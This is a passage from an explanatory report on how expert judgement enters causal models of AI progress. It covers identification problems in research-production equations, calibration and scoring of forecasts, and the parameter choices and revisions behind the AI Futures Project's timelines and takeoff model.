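# Expert judgement in causal models of AI progress: how it is used and how reliable it is

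## Causal models of AI progress and the places where expert judgement enters

A causal model of AI progress is a set of equations, or a diagram of linked variables, that describes how the inputs to AI research produce more capable systems. The inputs usually include researchers, computing power ("compute") and, increasingly, AI systems that do part of the research. Economists and forecasters build these models to estimate when AI will reach some milestone, such as the automation of programming, and whether progress would speed up once AI systems did much of the research. A model consists of a structure (the variables and which of them affect which) and magnitudes (the numbers that set the strength of each link). Researchers can measure some of the magnitudes, but many others have no usable measurement, so the modeller relies on expert judgement, meaning a knowledgeable person's estimate.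 The reliability of these estimates matters a good deal because one guessed exponent can decide whether a model produces runaway acceleration or progress that fizzles out.

### Trend lines and causal models

A simpler alternative to a causal model is to extend a trend line. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which is the time a skilled human needs for software tasks that the systems complete with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled roughly every seven months, and extending that trend gives a date when it would reach one month. This takes little judgement beyond the choice of period, but that choice affects the forecast. In METR's updated figures, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses, the doubling time is 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023.

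Extending a trend line can't account for a change in the inputs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates what happens if compute growth slows. In its model, the time horizon depends on training compute and the quality of algorithms, and algorithms improve in proportion to the compute that developers use for experiments. Because compute and time horizon had both grown at constant rates, the model implies that halving compute growth also halves the growth of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

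The model matches the trend line for past years, and the seven-year delay comes entirely from a causal claim about what drove past progress. That claim includes the assumption that only compute, never labour, limits the improvement of algorithms. Whitfill and his co-authors state this assumption openly, but it is debatable. Someone who expects AI systems to supply vast amounts of research labour will reject both the assumption and the delay.

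### A minimal model

Most models in this literature share a core that the economist Charles Jones wrote down in 1995 to describe how an economy produces ideas. A small version for AI needs four equations. The first describes how research produces gains in software efficiency:

dA/dt = δ × L^a × K^b × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, measured as the computation that a base year's methods need to reach a given performance divided by the computation that today's methods need. dA/dt is its rate of change. L is research labour, K is experiment compute (the computing power researchers use to test their ideas), and δ is a constant that sets the units. The exponents a and b are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. With a = 0.4, for example, one per cent more labour yields 0.4 per cent more research output. An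 exponent below one means diminishing returns, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The parameter β represents another kind of diminishing returns. When β is above zero, each further percentage gain in A takes more research than the last. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that the field can make only once.

Efficiency then combines with hardware:

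X = A × C

C is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system, and X is effective compute. If the efficiency of methods, A, triples and C also triples, X rises ninefold. The research institute Epoch AI, in a forecasting model it released in 2023, described effective compute as the physical compute a developer would need for the same performance if algorithms had never improved. (Tadepalli uses the term differently, to mean the research labour that a stock of chips supplies by running AI systems.) Multiplying A by C assumes that they are separate quantities. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from better data and from a handful of innovations that help mainly at large scale, in which case A and C are not really separate.

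Capability depends on the logarithm of effective compute:

S = s + k × log X

S is a score on some scale of capability, s is a starting level, and k is the number of points that each unit of log X adds. Every tenfold rise in X therefore adds the same number of points. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate a slope of about 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is some 15 points for every tenfold rise in compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked the shape of the curve on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. A single straight line relating log compute to log time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the families, over roughly four orders of magnitude,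 with some levelling off at the top. They treat this only as supportive evidence, because it covers just two families.

The last equation closes the loop:

L = H × u(S)

H is the number of human researchers, and u (uplift) is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies how much research each one does. Better AI raises u, which raises L. A higher L makes A grow faster, which leads to better AI.

With H, K and C held fixed, whether this loop can sustain an acceleration by itself depends on a, β and φ, where φ is the percentage by which research labour rises when effective compute rises by one per cent. A one per cent gain in A adds aφ per cent to research output, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas takes away β per cent. Growth speeds up if aφ is larger than β and dies away if it is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues derive the general rule by drawing such models as graphs with an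 elasticity on every arrow. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and in their basic models an acceleration sustains itself when the strengths of all the loops sum to more than one.

### What past data leave open

Imagine a modeller with perfect records of efficiency, labour and experiment compute. Over the period on record, AI companies hired researchers and bought chips together, so that L and K both rose tenfold, and research output at a given level of A rose 3.2 times. The modeller can conclude that a and b add up to 0.5. Nothing in the records says how the 0.5 divides between them. Yet automation raises L alone, and then the division is the whole question:

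| Change in inputs | Research output if a = 0.1, b = 0.4 | Research output if a = 0.4, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and compute both × 10 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 |
| Labour alone × 10 | × 1.26 | × 2.5 |
| Labour alone × 1,000 | × 2.0 | × 16 |

Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several sets of parameter values fit the data equally well but give different answers to the question being asked. Not knowing β makes the problem slightly worse. When A grows at a steady rate, β times that rate equals a times the growth rate of labour plus b times the growth rate of compute. If labour and compute grow equally fast, the modeller can recover only the ratio (a + b)/β. Tadepalli attributes the problem to the lack of natural units for a "level of technology", which means that data can determine only certain ratios of the parameters.

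Suppose the ratio is one, so that efficiency grows as fast as the inputs, and a + b = β = 0.5. The loop then sustains itself once φ passes 1.25 if a = 0.4, but only once φ passes 5 if a = 0.1. Two modellers with the same records but different values of a could therefore disagree by a factor of four about how useful AI must become before the loop sustains itself.

The real records closely resemble the imaginary ones. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that the number of researchers and the amount of experiment compute each grow about threefold a year, but they do not know how companies divide their research budgets between the two. They set the growth of total research effort at threefold as well. For those two inputs, that figure is right under any division, so it can't be used to infer the division. Similarly, when Whitfill and colleagues add human labour to their model in an appendix,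 the main equation stays the same provided labour and compute grow at similar rates. A good fit to the past therefore can't justify their decision to leave labour out.

There are ways around the problem, but each has a drawback. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) look at OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They infer the exponents from spending rather than from the growth of the two inputs. They reason that a firm in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to its elasticity, so compute's share of the research budget gives its exponent. They guess that this share is between 0.59 and 0.75, and use 0.67. If that guess is right, raising labour alone brings only a third of the returns of raising both inputs, and all their estimates fall below the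 threshold for an explosion.

Another approach is to compare projects instead of years. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected the compute costs and results of 151 computer-vision systems from 2012 to 2021, inferred each team's skill from its members' publications, and estimated separate exponents for capital and labour. They found that deep-learning research depends much more on capital than other American research does. Here too, someone has to judge whether exponents from vision research in the 2010s hold inside a large AI company today.

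Cunningham and his co-authors suggest a cheaper method: surveying research managers. The survey would ask how much more progress would follow from twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. An answer of "1.2 times" for twice the researchers implies a value of about 0.26 for a. Obtaining a person's judgement as a number is called elicitation.

### Four uses of expert judgement

Such a survey would supply magnitudes. Modellers also rely on judgement to choose a model's structure, set the threshold for a milestone, and adjust or check the output.

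The choice of model structure tends to attract the least notice and can do the most damage. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when neither input can replace the other and above one when they replace each other readily. With raw compute as the input, they got 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute. They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, each of which needs more compute as the leading systems grow. On the same data, labour and experiments came out as strong complements, meaning that extra researchers would achieve little without extra experiments. Cunningham and his co-authors, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Choosing between the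 two versions takes somebody who knows whether researchers at AI companies learn much from small experiments.

The predicted speed of progress depends heavily on this choice of formula. Under the minimal model's L^a × K^b, enough labour can produce any speed of progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which the two inputs are mild complements. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. The essay also quotes Epoch AI as saying that nobody has a good estimate of how strong the complementarity is.

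Epoch AI's 2023 model mixes data with judgement when estimating magnitudes. Epoch first took the yearly rate of algorithmic progress from a poll of its own staff, with an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude. It later replaced the poll with an estimate from computer vision. Because progress towards the kind of AI it was interested in might be faster or slower than progress in vision, Epoch multiplied this estimate by a correction factor, which also came from an internal poll.

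Thresholds are even harder to judge, because a capability score doesn't show when AI can replace a programmer or a scientist, so someone has to decide which score is high enough. Epoch AI derived its threshold partly from the amount of text an expert judge would need to read to tell an AI's scientific writing from a human's. Its internal poll gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a range of more than a hundredfold. Errors in the threshold shift the forecast date. If the time horizon doubles steadily every seven months, setting the threshold sixteen times too high makes the forecast four doublings, or 28 months, too late.

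Forecasters often adjust a model's output after running it. One contributor to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) shifted its median date from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages. Such adjustments are sensible when the forecaster knows of something the equations omit. They become a problem when people count their agreement with the output as evidence for the model.

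Suppose a modeller believes that the exponent a is 0.4, runs the model, and gets explosive growth next year. This looks absurd, so the modeller lowers a to 0.25, which moves the explosion to the 2030s. The result now seems about right, but only because the modeller adjusted the model until it did, without using any facts about AI. The exercise has some value because it shows that the modeller's beliefs about exponents and dates conflict, but it can't show which belief was wrong. Testing the model requires an outcome that the modeller couldn't tune it to match. For example, a model fitted to data up to 2022 could be compared with what happened by 2025. Having one group supply the inputs and another judge the output is a weaker safeguard, and weaker still if both groups formed their views from the same reports.

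Running a model thousands of times doesn't solve this problem. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of them, but warns that this figure is only a share of the draws, not a probability. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models drafted and human researchers checked, lists independent validation of influential models among the things the field lacks.

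### Calibration, scores and kinds of expert

"Calibration" is confusing here because it has two meanings. Economists calibrate a model by choosing its parameters to match data or accepted estimates, and both Tadepalli and Cunningham's group use the word that way. "Model fitting" is a clearer name for this. Forecasters call a person calibrated if her probabilities match how often events happen, so that events she gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. A modeller can calibrate a model in the economists' sense without anyone having checked a forecast.

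Forecasts are often scored with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave all ten a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21. A forecaster who gave all ten 95% scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. One who gave 90% to the seven that happened and 10% to the other three scores 0.01. A forecaster should therefore be able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, as well as being calibrated.

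Scores of this kind require observable outcomes. A question about a benchmark result next June resolves in June, but no future event will settle whether a was 0.1 or 0.4. Sarma and colleagues also list resolved forecasts among the things the field is short of. For most magnitudes in a causal model, the case for trusting an expert therefore has to rest on the expert's record on other questions.

The type of expert also matters. Domain experts, such as researchers at AI companies, know first-hand how much an extra thousand chips helps a project, but few have had much practice turning that knowledge into probabilities. Superforecasters are generalists who were selected for their high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They have that practice, but most see AI companies only from outside. The two groups can differ substantially on the same question. In a METR pilot study from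 August 2025, which Cunningham and his co-authors cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%. Analysts can combine such answers by weighting each person by their accuracy on questions with known answers, a method called performance weighting.

Model authors are a third kind of expert, and in practice they supply many of the numbers themselves. They know better than anyone what each parameter means. But they also know how each value changes the forecast date, which makes it hard to estimate a parameter such as an exponent without bias.

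## How model builders have used expert judgement

Small groups of people built most of the influential models of AI progress. The quantities they have had to guess have changed over the years, from how much computation a brain-like system needs to how fast AI gets better at choosing experiments.

### From brain comparisons to automated tasks

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could train a system with roughly human abilities. She combined forecasts of compute growth and algorithmic progress with "biological anchors", her estimates of the computation it would take to train something like a human brain. Records of past hardware gave her some data on the supply of compute, but the amount required was a judgement. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the anchors "intuitively compelling guesses" and argues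 that they fit both the progress since 2020 and how far AI still seems to have to go, though the latter is itself a subjective impression.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which issued a summary report in 2022, used expert judgement mainly to decide the structure of its model. Its members read the literature, talked to researchers and mapped the hypotheses disputed in debates about advanced AI, with links showing which hypotheses bear on which others. Users could attach probabilities to the map, but its main use was to locate disagreements. Two people whose forecasts differ by twenty years can use it to trace the difference to a particular claim, though they still have to find out who is right.

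Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model set the training requirement the way Cotra did and added the feedback from better AI to faster research. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and forecast how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) shares this core structure. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Cotra's median date was 2050, Davidson's settings gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything a person can), and GATE's median settings give 2034. Astral Codex Ten gives 2053 for Cotra and 2043 for Davidson.

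Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. With the newer figures, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier. That error came from inputs that people could later measure. Nobody has been able to check the brain-based requirement or the gap between 20% and full automation in the same way, so the correction is weak evidence of how good those judgements were.

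### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, released a new model that bases the training requirement on benchmarks instead of the brain. The group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland (Brendan Halstead joined them in 2026), each enter their own parameter values and get their own dates. They decided against taking dates from surveys of AI experts because experts disagree widely and few seem to have thought hard about the question. *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that data support some of the parameter values and that "the rest are intuitive guesses".

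In the first of the model's three stages, AI takes over coding. The authors extend METR's time-horizon trend, decide which time horizon would let an AI replace a leading project's entire coding staff (the Automated Coder milestone), and convert that horizon into a level of effective compute. Before that milestone, AI does a growing share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve, which the authors fit to their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today and to the effective compute level for the Automated Coder milestone.

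The second stage runs from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that matches the best human researcher in research taste, so the company no longer needs human researchers. Research taste here means skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. In the third stage, some simulations reach superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration fades until more compute becomes available.

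The same formulas apply in all three stages. A reader who had talked them through with two members of the team set them out in the comments on the December post. With A, K, L and β as in the minimal model, they are roughly:

Q = (α × K′^ρ + (1 − α) × L′^ρ)^(1/ρ)

dA/dt = T × Q × A^(1−β)

Q is the rate at which the project gets through experiments. K′ is experiment compute and L′ is coding labour, each adjusted for diminishing returns (by default, K′ is K to the power 0.65 and L′ is L to the power of about 0.5). The weight α sets their relative importance, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The default ρ of −0.155 makes them mild complements. T is research taste, which multiplies the value of every experiment.

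Measurements inform the estimates of compute growth, past growth in software efficiency and the recent time-horizon trend. Other quantities lie far outside anyone's experience, such as how much faster research would go if a company had unlimited coding labour but no extra compute. The authors' 90% interval for this speed-up runs from 2 to 201 times. The reader who summarised the equations also noticed that the estimates behind this part of the model are about human researchers who receive ten times the compute or endless coding help. The model then applies them to superhuman AI, which might design experiments that need less compute than those people design.

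The time horizon for Automated Coder is another such guess. In December, Lifland estimated it at around 125 years of human work. Kokotajlo called that "complete overkill" and used three years. The two figures are more than five doublings apart, which would take over two years at the 5.5 months per doubling that both men then assumed. The gap is smaller in their versions of the model because later doublings come faster.

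### Research taste: twelve answers and one evaluation

The speed of the later stages depends heavily on research taste, which nobody had measured directly when the model came out. The authors assume that taste among human researchers follows a skewed distribution in which each standard deviation of skill multiplies the value of a person's experiments by the same factor. Lifland put the best researcher in a thousand, who is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, at 3.7 times the median, which implies a factor of about 1.5 per standard deviation. A second parameter, the taste slope, sets how many standard deviations AI gains for a given growth in effective compute. The authors estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures, judging that taste would behave similarly.

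A survey of 12 respondents gives some support to the assumption of a constant factor. The authors compared the gain per standard deviation between a researcher at the 90th percentile and the top researcher with the gain per standard deviation between the median researcher and the top one. If the factor is constant, the ratio of these gains is one. The median answer gave a ratio of 1.01 when "top" meant the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 when it meant the best of 100. The authors warn readers to take this with "a huge grain of salt". Even if the 12 were a random sample of researchers, a 95% interval for the median would run from about the third-lowest answer to the third-highest.

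Even a bigger sample of respondents would only have judged differences among people, and the model extends the curve beyond the human range. If the constant factor holds at nine standard deviations above the median, an AI's choice of experiments is roughly fifty times as valuable as a median researcher's. The reader who calculated this figure had no idea whether it was realistic, and probably no one else would know either. The authors replied that the model caps taste, so growth is slower than exponential, and that the exponential form is only an approximation for the human range.

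These parameters determine whether the model allows what the authors call a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. This singularity occurs if each doubling of effective compute brings more than β doublings of taste. With Lifland's December settings, 38% of simulations met this condition. In his median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

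By August 2026 P-Zero Research had built an evaluation of research taste, and the forecasters saw its results before publication. Halstead reports a preliminary finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did about as well as expert humans on its tasks, all of which have answers that a grader can verify. Lifland raised his taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his multiplier for the top researcher from 3.7 to 4. Halstead, who was setting parameters for the first time, chose 2.69 and 4.35. Kokotajlo kept his slope of 3, which was already higher than the others', and his multiplier of 4.

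The strength of the taste loop is proportional to the slope times the logarithm of the multiplier, so Lifland's two changes together strengthen it by about 16%. Kokotajlo's loop is still 30% stronger than Lifland's revised one. Lifland's change in response to the evaluation was therefore about half as large as the remaining gap between him and Kokotajlo, who had access to the same evidence. The evaluation also measures taste at one point in time on verifiable tasks, and turning that into a slope for open-ended research requires another judgement.

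### Corrections to the AI 2027 model

The December model replaced the one behind *AI 2027*, and comparing the two offers a rare chance to see how much a model's structure matters. The older model drew on many people's opinions. For the period after coding is automated, its builders estimated how long humans alone would take to reach each further milestone and how much AI would speed them up. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes AI researchers estimating how much such help would speed up their work. They mostly answered "somewhat faster", and many modest boosts compounded into a takeoff of about a year. The forecasting company FutureSearch also contributed, and Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, sets out its staff's disagreement with the headline dates. According to *A deep critique of AI 2027's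 bad timeline models*, the team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it.

Despite all these readers, the published model contained an assumption that its authors had not noticed. It in effect set β in the minimal model to zero, so that doubling research output would permanently double the growth rate of efficiency. If β is above zero, the growth rate doubles at first and then falls back towards its old value. Efficiency ends up permanently 2^(1/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been, or four times as high if β = 0.5.

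The older model also left out experiment compute and gave early AI systems too large an effect on research, partly because of a bug. With Lifland's median parameters it put the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new model put it in December 2031. The authors divide the difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Type | Delay |
|---|---|---|
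| Diminishing returns, and smaller speed-ups from early AI systems | Mostly structure | about 2 years |
| Experiment compute added as an input | Structure | about 1 year |
| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | Magnitude | about 1 year |
| Other parameter estimates, mainly for time horizons | Magnitude | about 1 year |

Changes to the model's structure account for about three of the five years. This figure is approximate because the effect of each change depends on which others the authors have already made, but they say that remodelling changed their views more than new evidence did. The corrections required hardly any new facts about AI. Economists had included diminishing returns in models of research for decades, and a reviewer with that background and access to the equations could have found the problem before publication.

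Changes to a model's parameter values can also be large. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) kept the model's structure but moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Some of the reasons were measurements. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon suite, and new models had stayed on the faster trend of recent years. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required for Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This last change was not based on a measurement, and it removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time.

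The forecasters also gave a little weight to opinion inside AI companies, where some researchers kept predicting that automated AI research was close. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people do expect it must be some evidence for it. The logic is sound, but the evidence is weak, because a large and enthusiastic industry would include some such people in almost any case.

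The assumed shape of the time-horizon curve had the largest single effect. The authors expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less effective compute than the last, because they think AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of any length. When Kokotajlo assumed in December that every doubling takes the same amount, and kept everything else the same, his date for Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. All the corrections to the *AI 2027* model together moved the date by about as much, and the data so far give little guidance on the curve's shape.

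### The three-parameter uplift model

In December, the authors already knew about both weaknesses of the time horizon, the unknown threshold and the unknown shape of the curve. Kokotajlo wrote that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift (the increase in programmers' speed) if the data existed. When a reader asked how the results would look without time horizons, Halstead answered that he wanted other methods too but had run out of time before the launch.

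The August 2026 version added two, based on coding uplift and on revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduce the first through a model small enough to work out by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially:

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift and d is the doubling time of the gain. If U is the uplift at Automated Coder, the wait is:

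t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values are an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x at Automated Coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028 if counted from August 2026.

Each of the three numbers mixes evidence with opinion. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the low end of a METR study, as something like a lower bound. An Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 gave 4x, and a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. The choice among them has a large effect:

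| Uplift today | Wait if the gain doubles every 5 months | Wait if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 44 months | 31 months |
| 1.2x | 33 months | 23 months |
| 2x | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4x | 13 months | 9 months |

The doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The 4x figure was for Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthened the estimate to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose opinions he respects, had the impression that growth was slower.

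Staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but this need not distort the doubling time. If they always report three times the true gain, the true gain rose from 0.083 to 1, which is still a twelvefold increase, so the doubling time stays the same. Today's uplift is then 2x instead of 4x, and Automated Coder arrives 5 × log₂(3), or about 8, months later. In general, a bias that multiplies every gain by c leaves the doubling time d unchanged and shifts the date by d × log₂(c).

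That result assumes that the bias is constant and applies to the gain. If the first survey was accurate and the second overstated the gain threefold, the true gain rose only fourfold. After the same correction for Mythos Preview, the doubling time becomes a little over 6 months, and the wait from 2x is about 27 months. If employees instead overstate their total speed by a constant 20%, the true uplift went from 1.04x to 3.33x and the gain grew 56-fold, much faster than the surveys suggest. The AI Futures Project also notes that the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so part of the apparent growth could come from the change of sample and statistic.

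The third number, the uplift at Automated Coder, matters less. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x in the median case, and using that instead of 20x adds three and a half months. For comparison, moving the required time horizon from 1 year to 125 years adds 28 months at a steady four months per doubling. This lower sensitivity is an advantage of the uplift method, and the authors give it as one reason for preferring the method.

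A reader of the August post raised a more basic difficulty. Uplift multiplies what human programmers do, and any multiple of zero is zero, so a high uplift doesn't show that AI could work without them. For example, if humans must still do 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, programmers are 20 times as fast, but the company still needs them. The full model deals with this by letting the curve for automated tasks pass 100% at a finite level of capability. The authors chose that shape because they think it unrealistic that humans would stay better at some coding tasks forever. The step from "very helpful" to "able to replace everyone" therefore depends on their choice of curve, which the uplift data do not test.

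### Agreement among three anchors

The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score. The authors extended this curve and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it had just reached Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but they expected a slowdown and assumed five- to sevenfold growth instead. A hundredfold rise in revenue takes about seven months longer at sixfold annual growth than at tenfold.

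Time horizon, uplift and revenue are three anchors, or ways to set the level of capability at which coding counts as automated in the full model. Each forecaster combines the results from all three, giving uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo found that with his parameters all three gave nearly the same date. He stresses that he guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and that someone calculated them afterwards. The agreement made him somewhat more confident. A fourth calculation, which assumed that the world would continue at 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*, gave mid-2027 and encouraged him further.

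Agreement between these methods is evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Each anchor contains at least one threshold and one growth rate that Kokotajlo chose himself. Someone who already expects Automated Coder around 2028 may find the values that produce that date the most natural, even without calculating what they imply.

Averaging three estimates reduces error less when their errors are correlated. If each error has typical size σ and any two have correlation r, the error of the average has variance σ² × (1 + 2r)/3. With independent errors, the average's typical error is 58% of a single method's. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 93%, so the second and third methods add almost nothing. Nobody knows the correlation here, but there is reason to think it is high. All three anchors feed into the same model, with the same projections of compute and staff, which the team had not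 updated since December. If those projections are too high, all three dates are too early.

The authors write that they may have unknowingly chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, and that they did their best not to look at results while choosing. Lifland was an exception, because he saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo already knew the date that the time-horizon anchor gave, since he had been publishing dates from it since December. The new evidence for him was that two other methods agreed with it. His uplift parameters also partly reflected other people's views, because he had lengthened the doubling time out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt. If he had kept it at 3.5 months, the simple model would have given November 2027 instead of May 2028.

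The differences between the forecasters are more informative. All three had the same anchors and much the same evidence, but their median dates for Automated Coder, published in August, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. These dates include personal adjustments for things the model omits, but the 26-month spread still suggests that the date depends more on who sets the parameters than on which anchor they use. Kokotajlo's argument would be much stronger if different people had set the parameters for each anchor without seeing one another's work, and the dates had still agreed.

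### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, the forecasters were surprised by METR's investigation of how AI was affecting research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from these figures that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. The August model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets.

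A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is a much stronger claim than a 1.7-fold uplift for staff. In the minimal model with a = 0.4 and compute unchanged, research labour has to rise almost fourfold to multiply research output by 1.7. The figure therefore conflicted with a model whose authors already believed that programmers were working twice as fast as before.

One weakness of the test is that METR's figure is also partly a judgement. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI again accounts for 80% of the increase, the factor due to AI is only 1.24. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine all of the reasoning. According to the same post, Greenblatt, whose estimates had influenced Kokotajlo's,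 had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The episode also casts doubt on some earlier adjustments. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's intuition was that events would follow *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two, but the model gave later dates. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong, mostly followed the model, and added another year for caution. Lifland has repeatedly lengthened his forecasts to allow for unknown mistakes, and he cited his 2025 adjustment as one that now looked right. It looked right because a newer model gave later dates, since the milestone itself had not arrived. By November both men had moved their forecasts sharply earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as moving his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

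For their new forecasts, the team ran several simple extrapolations, most of which put that milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also kept the existing model, with all its guessed ranges, and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. The median among the rest was February 2027. Such filtering is a legitimate way to learn from data, but here the result depends heavily on the tails of the guessed ranges, the part of the model its authors had considered least. Of 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7, and those are the runs in which several guesses happened to take extreme values together. When the team also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

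Others read the evidence differently. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and expresses concern that some people are overreacting. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that company data contradict the extrapolations altogether. He says the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

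Lifland and his co-authors looked for the cause of the model's error in both its parameters and its structure, and reached no firm conclusion. They couldn't have identified the cause from one new number, because a higher coding uplift today, a steeper taste slope or a weaker limit from experiment compute could each raise the model's output to 1.7. Each of these changes implies a different pace for the following months.

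## Interviews and surveys on what drives AI progress

AI researchers see daily effects that model builders have had to guess at, such as how much AI speeds up coding and how much the compute available for experiments limits progress. Several groups have therefore asked researchers what slows their work and how much faster it would go with more help. The researchers mostly agree on which causal links belong in a model, but they differ widely on how strong those links are.

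### From a speed-up to an elasticity

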